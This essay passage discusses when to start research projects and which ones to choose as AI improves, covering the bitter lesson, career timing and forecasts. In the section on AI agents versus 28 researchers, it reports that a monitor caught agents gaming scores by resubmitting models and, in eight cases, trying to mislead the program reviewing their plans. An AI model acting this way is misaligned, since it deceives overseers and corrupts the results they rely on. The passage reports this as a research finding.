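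Paleka tested the idea on five papers he had worked on in 2024. He thought three were well timed. One of these was about stealing part of a commercial language model, and he thought researchers should generally report a security hole at once. The other two came too early. One described a competition in which teams attacked and defended language models, and its findings depended on models that were soon out of date. The other tested whether AI forecasters give consistent answers, before there were good AI forecasters to test. It took a lot of programming and ran to 56 pages, and he thought a quick 15-page paper might have been better.

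Paleka suggests assuming, as a starting point, that the time needed for coding halves every year. That may be too cautious for some programmers. It implies that coding became about four times faster between 2024 and mid-2026, but the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged rose by about twice that factor. That rise probably overstates the gain in useful work, though.

Suppose a project needs six months of coding and six months of work that doesn't speed up. Under Paleka's assumption, a researcher who waits two years to start can do the coding in 1.5 months, so the whole project takes 7.5 months instead of 12. Waiting saves 4.5 months of labour, but the project finishes 31.5 months from now, 19.5 months later than if the researcher had started immediately.

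Waiting makes sense only if nobody needs the result sooner. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* recommends postponing a project if waiting for the better tool and then doing the work with it would still produce the result by the time people will use it. Its example is a study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus, which would take five years today but which nobody could use until spacecraft are far better. A commenter added that once a project becomes easy, someone else will probably do it before the result is needed, so doing it early contributes less than it seems to.

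*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* recommends writing the proposal for a big project now and doing smaller ones first. Its example is doing ten small projects in six months and then the big one in two, instead of spending seven months on the big one alone. Those numbers are optimistic, because the big project would have to become 3.5 times faster in half a year. If coding time halves every year, even a project that was all coding would take five months. But the researcher would then have finished eleven projects in eleven months, which is still a good result.

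### What waiting costs

Researchers can't save up hours of work for later. Byrnes (2023) argues in *“Endgame safety” for AGI* that having every safety researcher hibernate for some years and then return to work is strictly worse than having them work both now and later. He is answering people who want to move effort from today's safety research to the last stretch before AGI, when researchers will know more. His argument is decisive against waiting idly, but not against Paleka's plan, in which the researcher does something else first.

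Byrnes also lists work that more people or faster tools can't speed up much. New concepts may take years to develop, and convincing people who find them counterintuitive may take years more. Teams also need time to build and test complicated infrastructure. Paleka partly agrees, and his reasons to act now include influencing a policy debate and drawing other researchers to a new problem, because ideas take time to spread. He adds that such work may not be worth doing unless the researcher has the credibility or a concrete plan to reach the right people.

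Safety researchers also face a deadline, which faster progress in AI capabilities can bring forward. Wehner (2026), in *Will we get automated alignment research*, forecasts that most capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities research has clearer feedback and relies more on engineering. If so, safety researchers who wait for a tenfold speed-up will start when more capable systems are already arriving faster. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, warns that even if AI can do safety research well, people may not leave enough time for it.

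AI may also save less time than its speed suggests. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who imagines one year with AI that makes research three times faster and another with AI that makes it ten times faster. Those two years would be worth 13 years of work at the old pace, but he thinks teams might lose half the benefit, partly through delays in putting the AI to use. Teams that prepare their code and working methods early should lose less.

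People also learn by doing the work. Mollick spent years building teaching games, and GPT-4 could later do much of what his team's elaborate software did, given only a few prompts. He writes that they could have waited, but that without those years he could never have got an AI to help him build a game. The value of such learning depends on how human and AI contributions combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts a model in which they add up, so that a person's work today will soon look negligible, with one in which human understanding multiplies what AI produces, so that expertise built now becomes more valuable as AI improves. A commenter replied that expert supervision probably won't be the bottleneck for long.

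The multiplicative picture seems more accurate at present, since people still have to choose problems and catch mistakes. It is a good reason to do some projects by hand, but a weaker reason to write a 56-page paper when a researcher would learn nearly as much from writing 15 pages.

Work that nobody finishes in time may still be useful. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a half-developed line of research gives people something definite to ask future AI systems to continue. One commenter thought short timelines still made such work about ten times less valuable, because the same hours could be spent on the safety of existing systems.

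Finally, the calculation assumes that progress continues whether or not anyone waits. That is nearly true when one graduate student waits, but false when a whole field does. If every biologist put off collecting data until AI could analyse it better, AI would have less data to learn from, and fewer biologists would be able to tell whether its answers were right. Gottbrath and colleagues were relieved to find a job size below which waiting never saves time, since otherwise "we would never get anything done". A reader of Paleka's post drew a more awkward conclusion that, by this logic, building better AI is the work that is always timely, just as improving a starship's engine is the work to do before launching it.

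### A test for a project

Before any significant technical work, Paleka recommends writing a short description of the goal and an explicit case for doing the project this year instead of in two years, with a quarter of the engineering time. Four questions help to make that case:

1. When will someone use the result? If a later start would miss that date, start now.
2. Which parts will AI speed up? Estimate each part separately, and assume no gain for parts that depend on patients, reviewers or committees.
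3. Can better tools be adopted midway? If they can, waiting saves labour but doesn't bring the finish forward.
4. What would fill the time instead? If the answer is nothing in particular, start now.

The best time to start often differs between parts of the same project. Suppose a psychologist plans to follow a group of patients for a year and needs six months of programming to analyse the data. They should start recruiting now, because AI can't shorten the year of follow-up, but they can leave most of the programming until the end of the eighth month. If coding time halves every year, the programming will take about 3.8 months by then, and the software will be ready just before the last data arrive. They should still write a rough version for the first few patients, in case the study is recording the wrong things.

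## Which research to choose, and what to hand to AI

A researcher can time a project well and still find that nobody needs the result once AI has improved. Sohl-Dickstein's advice on avoiding this starts from a short essay famous among AI researchers.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods able to use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Massively more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes, but researchers tend to work as if the amount will stay the same. If it did, adding their own knowledge of the subject would be one of the few ways to improve a system.

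Image recognition is the standard example. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, and two photographs of the same cat may have very few of those numbers in common. Researchers therefore hand-designed "features", descriptions of an image that change less than the raw numbers do. One of the best, SIFT, finds distinctive points such as corners and describes the pattern of light and dark around each with 128 numbers. Those numbers stay much the same when the cat is closer or tilted. A fairly simple learning program then sorted the images by their features.

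Sohl-Dickstein says people at top universities used to spend entire careers designing image features by hand. In 2012, a neural network that learned its own features from labelled photographs won ImageNet, the main computer vision contest, with an error rate of about 15%. The runner-up used hand-designed features and had an error rate of 26%.

Sutton tells similar stories about chess, Go and speech recognition. In each, adding human knowledge was satisfying and helped in the short term, but progress levelled off, and then a method based on search or learning did better.

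Sohl-Dickstein says that none of the work on image features is relevant today, which is a bit harsh. SIFT was useful for more than a decade, for example in stitching photographs into panoramas. The networks that replaced it also contain some human knowledge. As Sutton notes, they have convolution built in, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton's four examples are all cases where methods that relied on computation did better than methods that relied on human knowledge, so they can't show how often that happens. Still, anyone designing a system around what they know about a subject should ask how long that knowledge will be an advantage.

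### Substitutes and complements

Sohl-Dickstein concludes from this lesson that researchers should avoid problems that larger models will solve anyway, and should look for projects that become more useful as computing power and AI improve. In economists' terms, they should work on complements to AI instead of substitutes for it. When coffee gets cheaper, people buy less tea, which is a substitute, and more coffee filters, which are a complement.

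Suppose a specialised program finds 80% of the fractures in a set of X-rays, while a general model finds 60% and gains 10 points a year. The program's lead is 20 points today, 10 next year and zero the year after. By contrast, a technique that halves the compute needed to train a model would save $500,000 on a $1 million training run and $500 million on a $1 billion run, provided it still works at that scale.

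In image recognition, too, some work became more valuable as computing power grew. While some researchers were designing features, others were labelling the photographs for ImageNet. More computing power made the features obsolete, but the networks that replaced them needed the labelled photographs to learn from.

Sohl-Dickstein wants a project to be robust to both more compute and more intelligence, though these two criteria can favor opposite choices. Sutton wrote only about compute.

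| Work | As computing gets cheaper | As AI gets better at research |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed image features | Loses value | Loses value |
| A more efficient training method | Gains value | May lose value, because AI could find a better method |
| Measurements that nobody can repeat, such as records of an epidemic's first weeks | Gain value | Gain value |
| A good test of whether a model is honest | Gains value | Gains value until AI can design better tests |

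Inventing training methods looked very safe under the original bitter lesson, but it looks less safe now that AI agents can invent them too. Unrepeatable measurements hold up best. Sohl-Dickstein recommends them, along with building foundational datasets and doing work that sets the questions or common practices later researchers adopt.

### Seven questions about a project

Sohl-Dickstein also described his criteria for choosing his own projects. He said that AGI had partly shaped them, but that most would have been good advice in 1990.

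| Criterion | Question | Does it hold without AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | How much good would the project do if it worked perfectly? | Yes |
| Value at completion | Will it matter when it is finished? | Yes, but it rules out far more projects when AI is improving fast |
| Robustness to scale | Will more compute and better AI make it more useful? | Partly, since computing gets cheaper anyway |
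| Opportunity cost | What else could the time and effort go to? | Yes |
| Comparative advantage | Why are you the right person? | Yes, but AI changes the answer |
| Redundancy | How many other people are doing the same thing? | Yes |
| Strangeness | Could you do something weirder? | Yes |

He asks about a project's impact first, and stresses that it should be positive. Small projects are acceptable to him if they serve a larger, coherent goal. He worries more about ambitious projects that nobody can break into smaller steps.

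To judge opportunity cost, he asks how much of the work could be reused if the project failed, and how soon the first results would show whether the idea was any good. The second question deserves more weight than it used to get, because AI has made first results much quicker to produce. If a rough version takes an afternoon, there is little reason to spend a month arguing about the idea.

His examples of comparative advantage are good collaborators, special expertise, and access to computing power or experimental data. He warns researchers to be very suspicious if they think their advantage is a new idea, since success almost always depends on execution. Comparative advantage is the criterion that has aged worst, because AI is now very good at execution, at least in programming. Being a fast and careful programmer is a much smaller advantage than it was in August 2025, while exclusive access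 to patients, instruments or archives is still a large advantage.

Sohl-Dickstein thinks people neglect redundancy more than anything else on the list. If everyone who hears about a project thinks it is a good idea, he takes that as a sign that it is a terrible one, because ten other groups are probably already doing it.

A simple model shows how little an extra team can add. Suppose each of ten teams would take a year on average to solve a problem, and each is as likely to succeed in one week as in any other. On average, the first team to succeed will do so after 12/10 = 1.2 months. An eleventh team brings that forward to 12/11 ≈ 1.09 months, a gain of about three days. The eleventh team may win the race and publish the paper, but science gets the result only three days sooner. (He allows that companies sometimes have to do what their competitors are doing.)

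AI makes redundancy worse, because anyone can ask the same models for ideas. A quick check is to describe the field to several leading models and ask each for ten projects. If your project is on the lists, other people have probably thought of it too.

His last piece of advice is that "people never go weird enough". He argues that people will judge scientists by the few best projects of their careers, so it makes sense to take chances on unlikely ones. Suppose a scientist has time for ten projects. A safe project is worth 1, while a strange one has a 10% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. The average value is the same, but a scientist who picks ten strange projects has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one success ten times as valuable as any safe project. A doctoral student with time for only two projects has a 19% chance, so this advice is much easier for an established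 scientist to follow.

He thinks the best projects are ones whose importance you can explain very clearly, but that still seem a little odd to people for the first few minutes.

### The subjects he recommends

Sohl-Dickstein's list of subjects, which he calls massively incomplete, begins with using AI for science. His examples are modelling the inside of a fusion reactor, the weather or large groups of neurons, and discovering new materials.

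He also recommends studying AI models themselves. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, is in effect neuroscience on a system where researchers can inspect every connection. He thinks people could also do statistical physics, psychology and economics on models. He told the neuroscientists in his audience that they already had the right skills.

Safety research is on the list because the field is small and important. When he spoke, people hadn't yet agreed on how to classify the risks. He also wants more research on predicting what future systems will be able to do, particularly groups of interacting AI agents. In unpublished work, he and his colleagues had found that organisations made of AI agents were more capable than single agents but generally less aligned with what people wanted.

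His other suggestions are less technical: better user interfaces, fair access to AI and the wealth it creates, and government policy. He says governments are desperate for people with deep technical knowledge, but few such people want the job because it is stressful, pays less and leaves no time for research. Policy work may be the best suggestion on his list by his own redundancy test.

An Anthropic employee who tells scientists to study AI is recommending his own field, and he admits he does so partly "selfishly". But the recommendation passes his tests fairly well. Each new model gives scientists something new to study, so the subject grows as AI improves. The risk is that AI will take over part of the research, and it has already started to take over some of it.

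### Exploring with little time left

Sohl-Dickstein's advice to work quickly, in large teams, on well-defined targets is in tension with his advice to be weird, because it's hard to recruit twenty people to a project that sounds odd for the first few minutes. He regrets discouraging open-ended exploration, and his own best-known work gives him good reason to. The 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models had four authors, who borrowed an idea from the physics of diffusing particles. Other researchers turned the method into an excellent image generator only about five years later.

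The argument against exploring is that discoveries pay off later, and there may not be much of a later. Suppose a researcher has N years left in which their work will matter, and each year of ordinary work is worth 1. They could instead spend the first year exploring, with a 20% chance of finding a method that doubles the value of every later year. Exploring is then worth

0.2 × 2(N − 1) + 0.8 × (N − 1) = 1.2(N − 1).

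This is more than N only if N is greater than 6. By this calculation, exploring is worthwhile for someone with a thirty-year career ahead but not for someone who expects AI to take over in five years.

But AI also makes exploring faster. If it cuts the exploratory year to three months, the value becomes 1.2(N − 0.25), and exploring is the better choice whenever N is greater than 1.5. The numbers are invented, but both effects are real. A researcher at Anthropic told METR that people there now try far more ideas than before, which is an example of the second effect.

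This doesn't help with every kind of exploration. Observing one species for ten years can't be compressed into three months, and neither can developing a new way of thinking about a subject if that takes ten years. In computational fields, though, Sohl-Dickstein's advice may have been more discouraging than necessary, because speed no longer always requires a large team. A researcher who directs AI agents, as one did for the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, doesn't have to persuade twenty colleagues that a strange project is worth their time.

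### AI agents against 28 researchers

Sohl-Dickstein told his audience to force themselves to use AI for brainstorming, criticism, programming and data analysis, even where the tools were awkward. He had stopped making his own graphs. He also found that models, like graduate students, need a supervisor to give them a clearly defined task at the right level of detail.

A year later, Anthropic tested whether AI needed the supervisor's ideas at all. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, making up facts, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

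For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far, then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before testing it. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

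The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that achieves 60% of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 35% but a geometric mean of 24%. If it achieves no improvement on one of them, its combined score is zero.

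Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at about $4 an hour each would cost roughly $130 over that time, not counting the chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

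The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. Even if 150 methods were equally good, random variation would put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. So the size of the agents' lead is unreliable. The improvement is real, though, because for all ten failures the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents weren't told about.

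Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is harder to explain away. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents had still read a great deal of human research, but an experienced person's suggestion about where to start made no detectable difference.

The agents' ideas were not very varied. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, the dominant approach in the literature. But the human ideas don't seem to have been more original. On two of the failures, an AI judge gave the human ideas novelty scores of 36 and 41 out of 100, and the agents' winning methods 39 and 42. When the agents had to keep proposing ideas until the judge found one novel enough, their scores rose to 64 and 66. In a broader test of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on one failure and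 worse on the other.

Someone still has to check for cheating. A monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The experiment worked because people had already built good tests for these failures. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to others. People must notice a new kind of failure before they can assign it to an agent, and once they have built several sound tests for it, they may have done much of the work of fixing it. Building tests is therefore a strong complement to AI.

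### Choosing between proposals

AI does much worse at judging research when there is no score to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their ratings. Models then had to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs where the researchers had strongly preferred one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

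Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The test has only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is too large to rank the models reliably, and even Fable 5's 60% is barely within the range that luck could explain.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Counting only confident judgements made after discussion raised this to 68%, and counting only large differences in rating raised it to 77%. The human advantage is therefore on clear cases, among people who had discussed them, while the models had no such discussion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the only standard is agreement with experts, who could be wrong.

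*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave models a research goal and some results, asked which direction to pursue next, and compared the answers with the directions that the human authors had proposed, without treating the human choice as correct. Where models consistently differed from the human authors, they often chose to scale the work up or test it more generally. Different models shared some of these preferences, so researchers who let AI choose their next step may crowd into the same projects.

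*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models picked up the fields' tasks and general methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans, and on matching ideas they reached only 18% of the human level. But the benchmark measures resemblance, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had in 2026 would count as a miss.

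*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found nearly the opposite in political science. It compared AI's research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can design a good study that is very different from the one people chose to run.

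For now, researchers can sensibly hand AI the programming, the graphs, the literature search and any problem where success can be scored reliably. AI can also draft the design of a study once someone has chosen the question. Researchers should still choose the question and what to measure, and should check surprising results themselves. They should look for errors like the one GPT-6 Astra made in its pilot experiment for Epoch AI, when it mistook its own faulty set-up for a discovery.

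### How long human judgement will keep its lead

Humans have already lost their lead in some kinds of judgement. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models design experiments on fixed AI research problems, and the best model beats the human experts. It also reports that this ability has been doubling about every three months. Fixed problems are the easy case, because someone else has chosen the goal and the results show which experiments were worth running.

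Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. He finds rapid progress almost everywhere, including at tasks that are hard to check, though he thinks research taste may be one of a few slower areas. He estimates that four more years of existing trends would probably make AI superhuman at many of these tasks. This could happen much sooner if someone discovers a more efficient way for models to learn, and AI might be good at finding one because better learning is easy to measure.

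Four years from now is the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project's forecast for AI research itself is earlier. It predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which would need judgement at least as good as the best people's. The TASTE results suggest a later date, but only weakly, because a test with 92 pairs could easily miss a real improvement of 10 points.

The ability to choose good questions may not stay scarce after about 2030, and in AI research it could stop being scarce next year. That is still long enough to matter for anyone choosing a project now. People will probably keep their lead over AI longest in subjects where good and bad choices take years to tell apart, because developers will have little data to train AI on. But slow feedback also makes it hard for people to learn good judgement or prove they have it.

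### How researchers' work is changing

Some researchers already mainly check and edit AI's ideas, as Khanna, Putterman and Song did on the spanning-tree problem. For safety research, Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, AI agents find many promising methods, and people then refine them.

In political science, Hall and Myers recall that in January 2026 they explored whether AI could collect the data, run the analysis and write the paper. Hall said then that AI was coming for the empirical social sciences "like a freight train". By November the task felt almost trivial to them, and they had begun asking whether AI could also choose the research questions.

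## Planning a career or research programme when the date is uncertain

Forecasts of when AI will outperform the best humans run from next year to the second half of this century, and a researcher can't wait for the forecasters to agree. It is tempting to pick the likeliest date and plan for that. A better rule is to weight each possible date by its probability times the difference the work would make if AI arrived then. People who write about this question call that difference leverage. The value of a plan is the sum over all the dates:

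value = p₁ × leverage₁ + p₂ × leverage₂ + …

### Two researchers with the same forecast

Suppose two researchers each think there is a 25% chance that AI will overtake them in 2028, a 50% chance in 2035 and a 25% chance in 2045. One works on AI safety, and her work makes the most difference if AI comes early, because few other people will have worked on the problem by then. The other is a biologist who expects to find a treatment in 2030. If AI could find the same treatment as soon as it arrived, the difference he makes is how many years sooner patients get it.

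| AI arrives | Probability | Safety researcher's leverage | Weighted | Biologist's leverage (years) | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2045 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 15 | 3.75 |

The safety researcher's scores are invented. Given these numbers, she should plan mainly for 2028 and the biologist mainly for 2045, even though both think 2035 is the most likely date.

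The biologist could instead choose a quicker project, a treatment that would be ready in 2027 but help patients half as much. It would arrive 1, 8 or 18 years before AI, or 8.75 years on average. Halving that for the smaller benefit gives about 4.4, compared with 6.25 for the slower project. He should choose the slower project, despite a one-in-four chance that AI will make it pointless.

### The case for giving early arrival extra weight

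Most of the writing on this question is about people such as safety researchers. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that they may do too little to prepare for AI arriving soon (within 20 years) rather than later (in the five decades after that), even if early arrival is unlikely.

He gives two main reasons. Fewer people will have worked on the problem if AI comes soon, and we have a clearer view of what a nearby problem requires. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra year of work then counts for a tenth as much if other people are doing ten times as much. That gives

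value of work for early arrival ÷ value of work for late arrival = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (total late work ÷ total early work).

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate how work aimed at an early arrival of AI compares in value with work aimed at a later one. By their median estimates, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

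The first model assumes that your work doesn't affect how much other people do. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that work attracts more work, and that the total keeps growing exponentially until the solution is needed. The value of your work then depends on the percentage it adds to the existing effort. The median estimates give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which puts late arrival ahead by about half. The individual estimates also varied so widely that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest ones and 153 with the highest. The calculation shows that planning for an early date can be right even when that date is unlikely, but not whether it is right in this case.

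A year earlier, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* considered which kinds of work to do first. Ord thought direct research on a distant danger could be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, because it may turn out to address the wrong problem, while recruiting people or improving the overall strategy could be worth ten times as much now. He assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away, and he argued for postponing direct work, not for betting on an early date. But if AI arrives in 2028, there will be no later period in which to do that work with a better understanding of the problem.

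### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares leverage in three cases, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and sets aside how likely each case is.

Its main new point is that preventing AI from seizing control is worth more if the future that follows is good. Two of its authors separately estimated how good that future would be. One put it 29% higher if advanced AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other 54% higher, mostly because very fast progress would make it easier for a handful of people to take power. Both gave 2045 a lower value than 2035, largely because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. On these figures, concentrating on 2027 makes sense only for someone who can reduce the risk of an AI takeover by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in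 the 2027 case as in the 2035 case.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately pass this test. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-assisted coups, probably have the most leverage if the date is ten or more years away.

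The authors call many of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so their estimates support little more than the "not obviously" in the title. The reply also dates from January 2026. The evidence that led forecasters in November to expect AI sooner changes the probabilities, which Forethought had set aside, more than it changes the leverage.

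The two sides disagree most about growth. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources grow two- to sixfold in eight years. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, this growth makes each later hour of work count for less. Forethought also counts it as a benefit, because it provides more people and money. Which view applies to you depends on whether the growth would happen without you. Someone who only writes papers will be a small part of a much bigger field in 2035, while someone who trains five good students helps cause the growth.

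### One date or a mix

Ord still thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away, as he told Wiblin (2026) in July 2026. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He argues that when a forecast is this wide, plans should take the whole range seriously.

His best illustration is an older forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, which gave a 28% chance that AI would surpass top experts in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would ignore 65% of the probability. Kokotajlo now expects this sooner, but planning for a single term would still be a mistake.

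Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that a plan for making superintelligence go well is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. Applied strictly to every project, the first test would rule out nearly all doctorates. Both tests make more sense for a career or a research group as a whole, which would need to include something useful by the end of 2027 and something that still makes sense in 2035.

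Dividing effort between dates helps when returns diminish. If twice the effort always produces twice the value, a mix only gives an average of the separate plans, which can't exceed the best of them. Suppose instead that value rises with the square root of effort, so that half the effort produces 71% of the value. The safety researcher then does best by putting about 63% of her effort into the 2028 case, 36% into 2035 and 1% into 2045, which raises her total from 2.0 to 2.5.

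One person rarely gets such smooth returns, because half a doctorate isn't worth 71% of a doctorate. A group can spread its effort more easily by having different people prepare for different dates. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, partly because a fresh graduate has very different influence from a senior government official. The official can change a policy next year, while the graduate may need five years to gain influence and so has more to offer if AI comes later.

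One person can still prepare for both early and late arrival by first doing the work that matters only if AI comes early, then switching to other work if it doesn't. This order makes sense because the early work can't be postponed. But some work for late arrival also needs an early start. Forethought's examples include supporting politicians in junior offices, who might hold powerful ones by 2035 or 2045.

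A slow project can be worth doing even if there is a fairly high chance that it will come too late. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving before then. That reduces the book's expected value by 20%, so the book is the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. For someone who puts the chance at 60%, it would have to do more than 2.5 times as much good. Ord thinks the best option is often several times better than the second best, and guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. He also accepts that direct work on AI safety may deserve extra weight now, because fewer people are doing it than will be later.

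### Choosing for upside when no path is safe

The student who prompted Sohl-Dickstein's talk expected AGI in about three years, yet planned to finish a doctorate in two and then look for a postdoc and a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein advises people to act on such a forecast when they make career and personal choices.

The leverage rule is a partial defence of the student. If AI takes over research in three years, the choice of postdoc will hardly matter, so a career plan should mostly concern the cases in which academic careers still exist. The student might also have meant three years as a median, with a 50% chance that it takes longer. But these arguments defend only the career plan. If the student also wants to contribute something before AI takes over, the last two years of the doctorate are the main chance to do so, and the thesis should therefore be useful as soon as it is finished.

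He also argues that people give up too much for security, writing in his slides, "There is no safe option. Try for the best option." AI may disrupt any career, so nobody can reduce their risk below a certain level, and someone who picks the safer path may just be giving up reward.

The risk that AI will end a career doesn't change which of two careers is better if it affects both equally. Suppose a safe career has a 95% chance of success and is worth 6, while an exciting one has a 50% chance and is worth 10. Their expected values are 5.7 and 5.0. If AI has a 40% chance of wiping out whichever career you choose, those values fall to 3.4 and 3.0, and the safe one is still ahead.

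Timing can change the comparison. Suppose the rewards of the safe career come only after ten years, when there is a 60% chance that AI has eliminated it. The rewards of the exciting one come within two years, when that chance is only 10%. The safe career is now worth 2.3 and the exciting one 4.5. So the advice is a good argument against a long apprenticeship that someone endures only for the job at the end, but a much weaker reason to leave a dull job that pays well now.

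In his slides, Sohl-Dickstein asks researchers whether they would do something different if this were their last job, and whether they are just waiting for a future career. Both questions are useful whatever the forecast. He has left academia for industry, and he advises researchers who stay to do work they can only do there.

### Degrees, savings and the cost of being wrong

Fore (2025), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, reports the more extreme view of Jad Tarifi, who left Google and founded an AI company. He thinks young people who start a PhD are "throwing away" years of their lives because AI will have caught up by the time they graduate.

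Whether to start or finish a degree depends on how many years of it are left. A student one year from finishing gives up one year for a qualification that would still help in 2035 if AI takes longer than forecast, while a new student may give up six. Doctoral students spend most of their time on research, and those years aren't wasted if the research was worth doing without the degree. In medicine and law, a degree is part of the legal permission to practise, and governments may go on requiring a qualified human long after AI can do the work.

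Savings help whether AI comes early or late. Six months' expenses would let a researcher leave a job quickly for something more urgent if AI comes early, and help cover the losses from a wrong guess if it comes late. In a 2014 essay, Ord made a similar point about money, influence and earning potential, which people can redirect to whatever turns out to matter. How the savings are invested also matters. Forethought expects investments in today's leading AI companies to do best if AI comes early, since a longer wait gives those companies more time to crash or fall behind. Someone who works for one of them and also holds its shares could lose both income and savings if the forecast is wrong.

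Mistakes about the date mostly hurt junior researchers. If 2030 passes without AI that beats the best humans, Sohl-Dickstein will still have his reputation and probably a good job. A student who dropped out in the second year because of the same forecast may have no degree and no publications, and a foreign student may have lost the right to stay in the country. Sohl-Dickstein also expects the top few percent of people in a field to be in extreme demand for a period before demand falls to almost nothing. That is encouraging for people already near the top, but beginners may not reach it before demand falls.

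### Which choices hold under every date

| Choice | AI arrives in 2028 | AI arrives in 2035 | AI arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to direct AI and check its work | Helps at once | Helps for years | The tools change, but the habit of checking still helps |
| Divide a long project into parts that are useful alone | Some parts come out in time | All parts come out | Costs a little extra effort |
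| Keep six months' expenses in savings | Allows a quick change of job | Covers a bad guess | Covers a bad guess |
| Finish a degree with one year left | Costs a year | Helps | Helps |
| Start a six-year degree in 2027 | Too late | Leaves two years to use it | Leaves twelve years to use it |
| Found a new research field | Too late | May pay off | May pay off very well |

The first three are good choices whatever the date. Finishing a nearly complete degree usually is too, unless an urgent opportunity would disappear within the year. The last two are bets on a later date, which are reasonable as long as the researcher recognises them as bets. Work aimed at an early date can also keep some of its value if AI arrives later because, as Forethought points out, it builds a group of researchers who can move on to other problems.

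### When to revise the plan

Forecasts change too often for anyone to change careers each time they do. According to the *q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for when AI could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had hardly changed, but in November they moved those dates much earlier.

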